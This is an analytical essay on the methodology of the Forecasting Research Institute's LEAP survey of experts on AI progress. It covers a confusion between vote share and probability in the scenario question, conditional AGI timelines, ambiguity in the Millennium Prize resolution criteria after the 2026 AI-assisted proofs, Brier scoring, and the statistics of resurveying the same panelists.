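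The two numbers can be equal. FRI scores single-number forecasts by squared error, so a panelist's best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by how likely each one is. If a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance and is sure the voters will be unanimous and correct, then rapid has a 23% chance of getting all the votes and a 77% chance of getting none, so the best answer is 23%. But few people would expect several hundred experts to vote unanimously.

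The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), worked through a case with less reliable voters. Of the 57 people on an imaginary panel, 49 choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 13 choose it if it has not been. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should expect 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes for "rapid" (titotal's own total is 20). That is 37% of the panel, well above the forecaster's 23%.

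The experts' 23% is still the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for rapid, but it is little help in predicting which scenario will win. To come first out of three, rapid needs more than a third of the votes. One forecaster might think rapid has a 69% chance of getting just over a third and a 31% chance of getting no votes, while another is certain it will get 23%. Both would answer 23%, though the first gives rapid a 69% chance of winning and the second gives it none.

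The mistake also affects the comparison between the American public and the experts. Murphy and colleagues describe this question as one of the few on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did. But the public's higher average may only mean that they expect more experts to be impressed.

### Criticism and correction

Days after the launch, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticized the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in Effective Altruism. One complaint was that FRI had left the words "best matching" out of some of its summaries. Without them, readers would think that 28% was the chance of everything in the slow scenario coming true, even though a world with far less progress than the scenario describes would also count as slow.

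On 20 November Bouchard added the objection that predicting Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote is different from giving him a 55% chance of becoming president. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might well answer 100%. Under squared error their best answer is about 51%, but respondents would have to know how FRI scores them and work this out themselves.

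Connacher Murphy replied under the post, noting that such comments are not official FRI positions. Murphy agreed to restore "best matching" but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Murphy argued that asking people to predict a group's verdict draws on the wisdom of crowds and lets FRI reward accuracy on a question that would otherwise have no answer.

The argument moved forward when titotal separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

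- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI had asked the last of these. According to titotal, a footnote in the paper described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if FRI had asked the first. By 2 December FRI had revised the paper and its forum announcement to report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

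Ezra Karger told titotal that the error had no large effect on the paper's results, since several pieces of evidence support each of the five main findings. That is a fair point, because the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies also rests on forecasts about jobs and mathematics. But the scenario question comes closest to what the public wants to know, and journalists were likely to report the answers as statements of belief. Gizmodo reported in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* that the average expert doesn't believe in Silicon Valley's timeline for rapid progress.

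### What panelists thought they were answering

FRI could correct its paper but not the forecasts, and some panelists had probably misread the question too. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted on the forum that he had thought it was about the chance of each scenario winning the vote. The written rationales also suggest misreading, since two panelists argued about AI itself rather than how their colleagues would vote. One supported a high forecast for the rapid scenario by giving artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) about a 35% chance by the end of 2030, and the other called that scenario "unhinged".

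In the economic survey that FRI gave LEAP in February 2026, the median expert put the chance of a similar rapid scenario being the most popular choice at 20%, the same as the median forecast of the rapid scenario's vote share in Wave 1. An unlikely scenario's expected vote share should usually be higher than its chance of winning, because some people will vote for it even when it loses. Identical medians are what we would see if many panelists had treated the Wave 1 question as asking for a probability. But experts may also have become more confident of rapid progress between the two surveys, which could have closed the gap by coincidence.

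Karger uses a hypothetical panelist called Bob to explain why the survey doesn't just ask panelists what they think will happen. Bob will stubbornly call progress rapid whatever AI does, so his own view is of little use. But he may still be good at predicting what his peers will choose, and FRI can reward him for that. titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. One person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and are sure the panel will recognize it, while another might give the same answer because they expect the panelists to vote at random.

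titotal's solution is to ask for each belief separately: the chance of each scenario, the chance that each will win the vote, and the share of panelists who would recognize each scenario if it came true. FRI could score the second forecast in 2030, along with the part of the third that applies to whatever happened. The first would show what experts believe about AI. The extra questions would lengthen the survey, but two of the three would be enough to prevent the confusion of Wave 1.

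FRI used the same "percentage of panelists" wording in its questions about AI's cognitive limitations in Wave 2 and barriers to AI adoption in Wave 3. The wording causes less trouble there because whether a limitation is "serious" is a matter of judgment. The share of experts who think so is a natural thing to forecast, and nobody is likely to mistake it for the chance of an event.

### How much progress does "slow" assume?

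Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves, because even the slow one includes robots that load dishwashers, songs as good as a major label's and software that does half of an experienced programmer's day-long freelance jobs. Bouchard considered this scenario close to AGI, put its chance of arriving by 2030 at well under one in 1,000, and wanted the lowest option to describe stagnation or modest gains. Such an ambitious "slow" scenario may draw panelists towards higher forecasts overall.

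Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed having recommended a major grant to FRI, thought most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. Murphy said some panelists believed the scenario had already happened. Murphy added that FRI had tested a version of the question with a section on current capabilities, but that longer questions tire respondents and make their answers worse.

Tereick argued that if experts had thought the slow scenario was a high bar, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard answered that people could also have used a very high figure to dismiss the problem, by claiming that respondents had seen past the wording. Bouchard is right that only a second version of the question, with a lower floor, would show how much the wording matters. The effect can be large. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI outperforming humans was 2047 when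 the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations".

Bouchard's other example was less relevant. In an earlier FRI study, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events like being struck by lightning. Murphy replied that this shows how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, which is a different problem from the phrasing of the scenarios. FRI is testing the effects of wording within LEAP and plans to publish the results.

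Later events support Tereick's view of the software in the slow scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) noted in its post on Wave 8 that the record on METR's benchmark in May 2026 was already about three-hour tasks at 80% success. The slow scenario requires longer tasks but only about 50% success, and it allows until the end of 2030. It is harder to argue that the scenario's robots already exist. In December 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, although their definition was more detailed than FRI's.

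This unevenness could complicate the vote. One panelist expected rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics. If that is the case in 2030, voters could agree on every fact and still split between "moderate" and "rapid" because some give robotics more weight. FRI anticipated such cases and told panelists to pick the scenario that fits best "in sum", but it gave no rule for weighing one field against another.

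### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

Instead of voting in 2030, panelists can settle a question that lacks outside data with a nowcast, in which they estimate the current value of a quantity when the deadline arrives. FRI would use this method for the work-hours question only as a last resort. Unlike the answer to the scenario question, the share of work hours has a true value, even if nobody knows it. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' estimates of this kind proved accurate in hindsight.

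FRI can also score people against one another, using what Murphy and colleagues call intersubjective metrics. They name two candidates but say little about how either works.

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and others proposed in 2021, two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question, and each person earns more the closer they come to predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard at finding the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. The weakness is that this method discourages forecasters from using private knowledge. An AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model might think a milestone has a 60% chance but expect outsiders to say 20%, and would then do best by answering 20%.

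Choice matching, which Jakša Cvitanić and others described in 2019, is designed for multiple-choice questions such as the scenario vote. Each person picks an option and predicts how everyone else will answer. Their reward depends partly on their own prediction and partly on the predictions of others who picked the same option.

Suppose that people who honestly choose "rapid" predict on average that 50% of the panel will do so, while people who choose "moderate" predict 20%. A panelist who believes progress has been moderate, and who also expects 20% to choose "rapid", might want to vote "rapid" to raise alarm. That vote would tie part of the panelist's reward to people whose predictions seem 30 points too high, whereas a "moderate" vote would tie it to people whose predictions seem right. Honest voting therefore gives the higher expected reward as long as people with different opinions also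 make different predictions. If both groups predicted 35%, lying would not lower the panelist's expected reward.

FRI lists the scenario vote under "ground truth" because the number of people who choose "rapid" in December 2030 will be a real count that forecasters can get right or wrong. Murphy and colleagues use "intersubjective resolution" only for questions that FRI would settle by comparing panelists' forecasts with each other, so the scenario question is consistent with their statement that no question in the first three waves uses it.

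The survey page's plan to collect "the forecasts" with an intersubjective metric added to the confusion. This probably refers to the 2030 vote, where choice matching could encourage panelists to vote honestly. In the forum reply, Murphy used the term more broadly, for any question about the group's own judgment.

### The AGI question in Wave 8

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried a different form of panel-resolved question. It asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. A majority will either agree or not, so the answer really is a probability. A panelist certain that support would never rise above 30% would answer 0%.

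The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The median expert forecasts for the date were 2039 (25% quantile), 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

FRI's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, without the condition. But the experts named those years on the assumption that a majority will agree before 2100, which they considered only 80% likely. To find the overall chance by a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8. Treating the medians as if they came from one person gives:

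| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058, so the condition makes the headline date seven or eight years earlier. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also 40%, compared with a conditional chance of 50%.

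The condition affects skeptics' answers most. A skeptic might give AGI a 30% chance this century but think it would probably come by 2045 if it came at all. That person counts as expecting AGI earlier than the median expert, despite giving it only a 15% chance by 2045.

It could also distort a comparison between waves. Suppose a skeptic at first gives AGI a 20% chance, with a median year of 2040 if it happens, because only a sudden breakthrough seems able to produce it. Later the skeptic decides that steady progress could get there too, and answers 70% and 2060. The median year is now 20 years later, but the skeptic's overall probability of AGI by 2060 has risen from at most 20% to 35%. FRI could avoid this by multiplying each panelist's probability of AGI by their probability that it arrives by a given year if it happens, before combining the panelists' forecasts.

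The post also defines AGI in two ways. The definition given with the question requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. A footnote instead dates AGI to the first year in which an AI product on the market outperforms the best humans at nearly all non-physical work.

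The footnote sets a higher standard of performance but has no cost limit, and it would allow AI to fail in a few occupations as long as it could do most work tasks. It also doesn't require a vote, so AGI would arrive once such a system existed, whether or not anyone on the panel agreed. The post presents the 80% figure as applying to the longer definition, so panelists probably used that one.

### Does agreement follow the facts?

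Suppose 45 of 100 panelists believe AGI exists and 55 don't. If 15 of those 55 leave the panel, the believers become a 53% majority, and AGI counts as having arrived under FRI's rule, even though neither the technology nor anyone's opinion has changed. Replacing those 15 with newcomers who believe AGI exists would have a similar effect.

FRI has a partial safeguard for the scenario vote. If the panel's makeup changes significantly, or the panel no longer exists, FRI will recruit another one with 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy experts. This fixes the mix of professions, but the balance of opinion within each could still differ. The mix also differs from that of the panel in the launch paper, which was 22% computer scientists, 20% economists and 22% industry staff. FRI doesn't say whether it will weight the votes. Forecasts differed little between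 professions in the first three waves, so the mix may not matter much, but it could if the professions disagree more by 2030.

The AGI vote is much harder to protect. Wave 1's experts were 37 on average, so they will be about 62 in 2050. A mid-century vote would need new voters and perhaps a new organizer, so forecasters have little reason to expect their forecasts to be scored, and many will predict when AGI will exist instead of when the panel will agree that it does. Most forecasters may expect those dates to be close together, but a panel could take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

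What counts as "moderate" progress can also change as people get used to new technology. A system that would have amazed experts in 2025 may seem ordinary to those voting in 2030. FRI reduces this risk by describing specific tasks and comparing AI with professionals as they were in 2025. Even so, the panelists of 2025 disagreed about whether the slow scenario had already happened when they were all judging the same AI systems.

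In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to forecast several major risks under specific progress scenarios, to help estimate how much danger rapid progress would add. Two panelists who interpret "rapid" differently may give different risk forecasts even if they agree about how dangerous any particular AI system would be.

FRI could measure this problem now by holding the scenario vote early and asking panelists which of the capabilities in the descriptions already exist. If panelists who select the same capabilities choose different scenarios, they disagree about how to read the descriptions, and the 2030 result will partly reflect that disagreement.

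## The Millennium Prize question: when wording meets events

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so a forecast about one seems much easier to settle than a forecast about "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress. In Wave 2, FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) chose the seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when the panel answered in August and September 2025.

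Murphy and colleagues print the full resolution criteria, which work as follows:

- A "yes" requires "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found".
- The solution must come from AI or from "humans who testify to substantial AI assistance".
- Assistance is substantial if at least three of five mathematicians who specialize in the problem's field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".
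- If there are no credible reports, the answer is "no".

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |
| Dan Mayland (superforecaster) | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the historical rate implies. One solution in 25 years implies a 4% chance each year, which comes to 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. An expert who expected no speed-up from AI, but assumed that whoever solved the next problem would rely on AI, could have given almost the same answers for 2027 and 2030. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that this rate was too high, because the problems had been open for about 100 years on average.

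### Three readings of one question

The rationales show that panelists had different events in mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists with high forecasts tended to count any AI help that meaningfully sped up the research, while those with low forecasts tended to count only a contribution that was unlikely without AI. The second reading is closer to the institute's criteria.

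Many people with low forecasts also assumed that the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for awarding the prize applied. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute can award a prize only if a refereed journal or another approved outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. To win a prize by the end of 2027, a proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025, within about four months of the survey. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for this reason, but 40% for 2030.

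FRI's criteria don't mention these conditions. They require a report from CMI, which CMI could in principle make without awarding a prize. The background text even suggested that a problem could count as solved before CMI awarded the prize. It described Grigori Perelman as having solved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, when he first posted his proof online, although CMI did not award the prize until 2010.

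People who agreed about AI could therefore give very different answers. Suppose three panelists all see a 50% chance that AI will have helped with a proof by the end of 2030, a 25% chance that a proof will have depended on AI by then, and a 10% chance that CMI will have awarded a prize for such a proof by then. The panelist who counts any help answers 50%, the one who counts only essential help answers 25%, and the one who expects CMI to apply its prize rules answers 10%. Their answers span the middle half of the experts' forecasts, even though they disagree only about what the question means.

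However, the waiting rule can't explain all of the real disagreement. It matters a great deal for 2027 and very little for 2040, so if it had been the main cause, the experts' answers should have been closer together for 2040. Instead, they were slightly further apart when measured in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The odds at the top of the middle half of answers were about eight times those at the bottom for 2027, nine times for 2030 and ten times for 2040.

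Different ideas of "substantial" help would still matter in 2040, but panelists also disagreed about what AI could do. Some cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. One expert on the other side cited CMI's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to any of them. Several panelists thought that current systems could apply known techniques but could not produce the new concepts a solution would need.

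### Two proofs in 2026

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow do not always have well-behaved solutions. The agents found a case in which part of the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and another AI model took 17 more to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

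Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote on his website that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he began in a simpler setting and guided the search towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

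Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge had also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

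### Do the proofs count?

FRI's criteria start with a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI), which has welcomed both results without clearly confirming either. CMI's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". But the update added that mathematicians still had hard work ahead to reach "the required state of rigorous human understanding", and it defended the unhurried pace of CMI's evaluations.

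CMI's own list of the problems was no more decisive. On 21 November it showed Navier–Stokes as "Active" and the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved", according to a Japanese guide, 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026). A lenient judge could treat CMI's statements as reports that AI had found solutions, while a strict one would say CMI had only reported other people's announcements. FRI can't settle this by asking CMI, because CMI's rules forbid it to accept requests to recognize a solution's status.

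Both proofs seem to meet the requirement that AI produced the solution or that humans testify to its help. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof themselves, so FRI could count it as a solution by AI and might not need the five mathematicians. The Riemann proof better fits the rule about human testimony, since Alpöge has described what Claude contributed.

The five mathematicians would then have to judge that contribution. They would surely call it important, but would struggle to judge its originality until someone explains the argument in a form people can follow. Whether people could have managed without AI depends on the part of the solution. The formal proof clearly needed AI, since the Lean code is probably longer than everything humans have ever written in that language. But another mathematician could perhaps have thought of Claude's late suggestion.

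If FRI also put the Navier–Stokes proof to a vote, the specialists would face a similar difficulty. OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. Their earlier solution contained the infinite speeds but required an external force not smooth enough to meet CMI's definition of the problem. They might have overcome that obstacle themselves in a few years. FRI did not specify whether "could not have been produced" means by 2026, within a decade or ever.

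FRI also left the deadline unclear. If CMI confirms in 2034 that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, the answer for 2027 might change to "yes", because AI had helped solve the problem before the deadline, or it might stay "no", because no credible report existed when the deadline passed.

As of early December 2026, the question has probably not resolved for any of its dates. FRI doesn't appear to have announced how it will treat either proof. It should decide before the end of 2027 whether to use the date of the proof or the date of CMI's report. The date of the proof is closer to what FRI asked and matches how the background text dated Perelman's solution. But choosing it would penalize panelists who, like Mayland, read CMI's rules. FRI could avoid that by publishing the question's 2027 scores under both interpretations and leaving them out of its accuracy prizes.

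### What the Brier score would show

Written as a formula, the Brier score is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the proofs count for all three dates, the median expert's 10% for 2027 scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The 20% for 2030 scores 0.64, and the 60% for 2040 scores 0.16.

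Those scores would be quite different if FRI waited for CMI to award a prize. Even if a journal published one of the proofs this month, CMI could not act on it before December 2028. If the prize took as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture, which took more than seven years, it would come in about 2034.

| How FRI settles the question | 2027 (forecast 10%) | 2030 (forecast 20%) | 2040 (forecast 60%) | Average |
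|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the proof counts | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| The date of the prize counts, and CMI awards it by 2030 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| The date of the prize counts, and CMI awards it in the 2030s | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The forecasts and the mathematics are the same in every row, but the average score is nearly eight times worse in the top row than in the bottom row. The difference is even greater for Mayland's forecast of 2% for 2027, which would score 0.96 if the date of the proof counts and 0.0004 if the date of the prize counts.

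Even a score of 0.81 would not show that 10% was an unreasonable forecast. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a forecaster who judges those chances perfectly will still get that score on a tenth of them. The result is some evidence in favor of a forecaster who said 40%, since that forecaster gave the proofs four times the probability, but someone whose forecasts are usually too high can easily do well on a single question.

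A longer record would be much more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance. If the forecasts were sound, we would expect about two of the events to happen, and there would be only about a 1% chance of six or more happening. If six did happen, we would have good reason to think the forecasts were too low.

The events must be unrelated for this to work, but the two proofs were related. Both came from a rapid improvement in AI mathematics during 2026, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have been surprised twice. The outcomes for the question's three dates are even more closely related, since a proof in 2026 could settle all of them at once. The three scores in the top row therefore don't count as three separate failures.

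The rationales can contain information that the score does not. One panelist might have given 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, and another because they thought AI could not have such ideas. Both would get the same score, but only the second would have been wrong about the technology. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, since the Navier–Stokes proof came 20 months after the remark that many panelists cited, though it came from a rival company. If FRI sorted the rationales by the reasons given, it could check which arguments about AI were right without waiting for CMI.

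### Asking again in better words

This misunderstanding does less damage than the one over the question about AI in school lessons, which panelists read in opposing ways and Murphy and colleagues dropped. In an invented example, half of a panel estimates the share of lessons that use AI and the other half estimates the share that don't. Answers of 20% and 80% could then express the same belief, and their median would mean nothing. On the Millennium Prize question, faster AI progress should raise the forecast under every reading, so the median is still a rough guide to how optimistic the experts were, even though we can't say exactly which event they gave a 20% chance.

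FRI could make the Millennium Prize question clearer next time by splitting it in two. Four of the seven problems remain open, so it could ask when AI will produce or help produce a computer-checked proof for another one, and separately when CMI will award a prize for a solution that depended on AI. Separate answers would distinguish forecasters' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about how quickly CMI acts, much as titotal proposed to separate AI progress from the panel's vote on it.

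Rewording the question can't fix the forecasts from 2025, because panelists now know about both proofs. Few could reliably say how they would have answered a clearer question before the news.

Rewording a question also makes change harder to measure. Suppose experts gave an event an average probability of 20% under the old wording and now give it 50% under the new one. The 30-point increase could reflect a change of mind, a different question or both. FRI could find out by randomly giving half the panel the old wording and half the new. If the old wording now produced an average of 35% and the new one 50%, about 15 points of the increase would come from changed beliefs and the other 15 from the new wording. These estimates would be less precise, because each half would contain only about 130 experts.

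Keeping the old wording would not guarantee that people answer the same question either, because CMI's statements have drawn attention to its rules. A panelist who overlooked the two-year wait in 2025 and gave 20% for 2027 might now answer 1%. In the data, that drop would look like growing skepticism, even if the panelist had become far more impressed by AI.

FRI could catch such cases by asking a follow-up question, "Does a proof count before CMI awards the prize?" It could then compare each panelist's answer with the rationale they wrote in 2025, and measure changes in belief among those whose reading of the original question had stayed the same. A new sample of experts would have no earlier rationales to compare.

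## The Technological Richter Scale question: asking the same people twice

The first question FRI repeated was how much AI will have affected human society by 2040. Panelists answered it in Wave 1 (summer 2025) and again in Wave 8 (April and May 2026). They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and election forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society, much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes.

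LEAP uses levels 5 to 10 of the scale. Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute give examples for the top four:

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

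Each panelist divides 100% among the levels. Their expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those percentages. For example, someone who gives 2% to level 5, 8% to level 6, 25% to level 7, 35% to level 8, 20% to level 9 and 10% to level 10 has an expected level of 7.93.

Every step on the scale counts equally in the expected level. A panelist who is certain of level 8 and one who gives levels 6 and 10 equal odds both have an expected level of 8. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, as each step on the earthquake scale means ten times the ground motion, the second panelist would expect about 50 times as much impact as the first. FRI doesn't say that the levels work this way, but because they might not be evenly spaced, a change in the expected level shows which way opinion moved more reliably than how far.

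FRI left this question unscored, so repeating it can show whether panelists changed their minds, but not whether the change made them more accurate. The question is still well suited to repetition because it doesn't depend on a test score or usage figure that can go out of date, as the 19% on the FrontierMath page did.

### Nine months of change

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves (matched respondents), including 264 experts and superforecasters.

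| Group | Expected level, Wave 1 | Expected level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters closed about half of the gap between themselves and the experts, while the public fell slightly further behind.

FRI doesn't divide the 264 matched respondents into experts and superforecasters, but other results from Wave 8 allow an estimate. In that wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US to be positive, and 50.9% expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among group sizes up to 60, only 53 gives both percentages (37/53 and 27/53). So at most 53 of the matched respondents were superforecasters, and at least 211 were experts.

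The panelists' first choices, the levels to which they gave the highest probability, changed more noticeably. The share of matched experts whose first choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43% in Wave 8. Small revisions can change this measure a lot. A panelist who moves from 36% on level 7 and 35% on level 8 to 35% and 36% has a new first choice, but their expected level rises by only 0.01.

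FRI describes the shift as a move towards levels "more akin to" a technology of the millennium, but its figures suggest that most of the movement was lower on the scale. A panelist's expected level equals 5 plus the chances they give AI of reaching at least level 6, at least level 7, and so on up to level 10. A rise of 0.20 therefore means that those five chances rose by 20 percentage points in total. Experts' average chance of level 9 or above rose from 32% in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8, which accounts for only three of the 20 points. Much of the rest probably came from greater confidence that AI will reach at least level 8. The comparison is rough because the 32% and 35% cover all the experts in each wave, while the 0.20 covers only those who answered both.

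FRI also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Its summary does not make clear whether these shares cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters or also the public, whose average appears in the same passage.

The reported split is some evidence that the public is included. Together, the experts and superforecasters rose by about 0.24 on average. If their changes followed a bell curve and 26% of them moved by more than a level, about 19% should have risen that far and 7% or 8% should have fallen that far. The reported split is more even than this. Under the same assumptions, it fits an average rise of about 0.08, close to the public's 0.07. But changes of opinion need not follow a bell curve, so FRI would have to publish the shares for each group to show whether the public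 is included.

### What separate averages would have shown

If FRI had published only the average for everyone who answered each wave, readers would have seen the probability experts gave to level 9 or above rise from 32% to 35%. A difference of this size can easily come from changes in who took part.

Suppose ten experts answer the first survey. Six have an expected level of 8.5 and four have one of 7, so the average is 7.9. Two of the four skeptics then lose interest and leave. The other eight give the same answers the second time, but the average rises to 8.1, about as large an increase as the one among LEAP's experts. An analyst who compared only the eight people who answered both surveys would find an average of 8.1 each time.

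Departures can also hide a real change. If all ten experts had raised their answers by 0.2 and three of the six optimists had left, the average would have fallen from 7.9 to 7.8.

Raking can't fix either problem unless skepticism goes along with one of the characteristics used for the weights.

### The gain in precision

Matching also makes the estimate of change more precise. Let s be the standard deviation of people's answers in each wave, r the correlation between a person's first and second answers, and n the number of people who answered both times. The variance of one person's change is

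s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

and the standard error of the average change is

s × √(2(1 − r)/n)

With two independent samples of n people each, the correlation r is zero and the standard error is s × √(2/n). If the same people answer both surveys and r is 0.75, the standard error is half as large. A team using fresh samples would need four times as many people in each survey to get the same precision. Repeating the survey with the same people helps because lasting differences between them mostly cancel when one wave is subtracted from the other. A committed skeptic, for example, lowers the average in both waves by about the same amount.

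If s is 1.2 levels and n is 211, independent samples give a standard error of 0.117. The experts' rise of 0.20 would then be 1.7 standard errors, a little below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. If each person's two answers are matched and the correlation between them is 0.75, the standard error is 0.058 and the same rise is 3.4 standard errors.

FRI's summary does not give s or r, but the share of people who moved by more than a level gives a rough estimate of how much the changes varied. If 26% moved that far and the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.87 levels. The 95% interval for the average change would then run from about 0.08 to 0.32 for the 211 experts, and from about 0.16 to 0.62 for the 53 superforecasters. Raking would make the experts' interval somewhat wider. Both groups very probably moved up, but it is much less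 certain that superforecasters moved more than experts, because the 0.19 difference between them has a standard error of about 0.13.

### Earlier attempts to measure change

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier attempt to survey the same people twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey about the future of AI. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. Both times, the researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The matched group gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second.

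The forecast from the full 2016 sample was 2058, and the forecast from a new sample of 289 researchers in 2019 was 2060. Comparing only these separate samples would suggest that opinion had hardly changed.

Neither comparison is conclusive. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, since it came from only 49 people. The separate samples were asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked their new sample about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier standard than "every task", so it should produce an earlier date. The dates could therefore be nearly identical even if experts had grown more skeptical, as the matched group did.

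The 2019 replies also show how losing respondents can change a sample. Of the people who didn't reply, 29% had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. In the new sample, researchers with such degrees expected human-level machine intelligence much sooner than those who had studied in North America. Losing people like them may help explain why the matched group's original date, 2062, was later than the full 2016 sample's 2058. The evidence for this is weak, though, because no characteristic significantly predicted who would reply in an analysis that included several at once.

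The best-known shift in expert opinion comes from surveys that drew a new sample each time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Researchers surveyed a year earlier had given 2060, and the date had moved by only one year in the six years before that.

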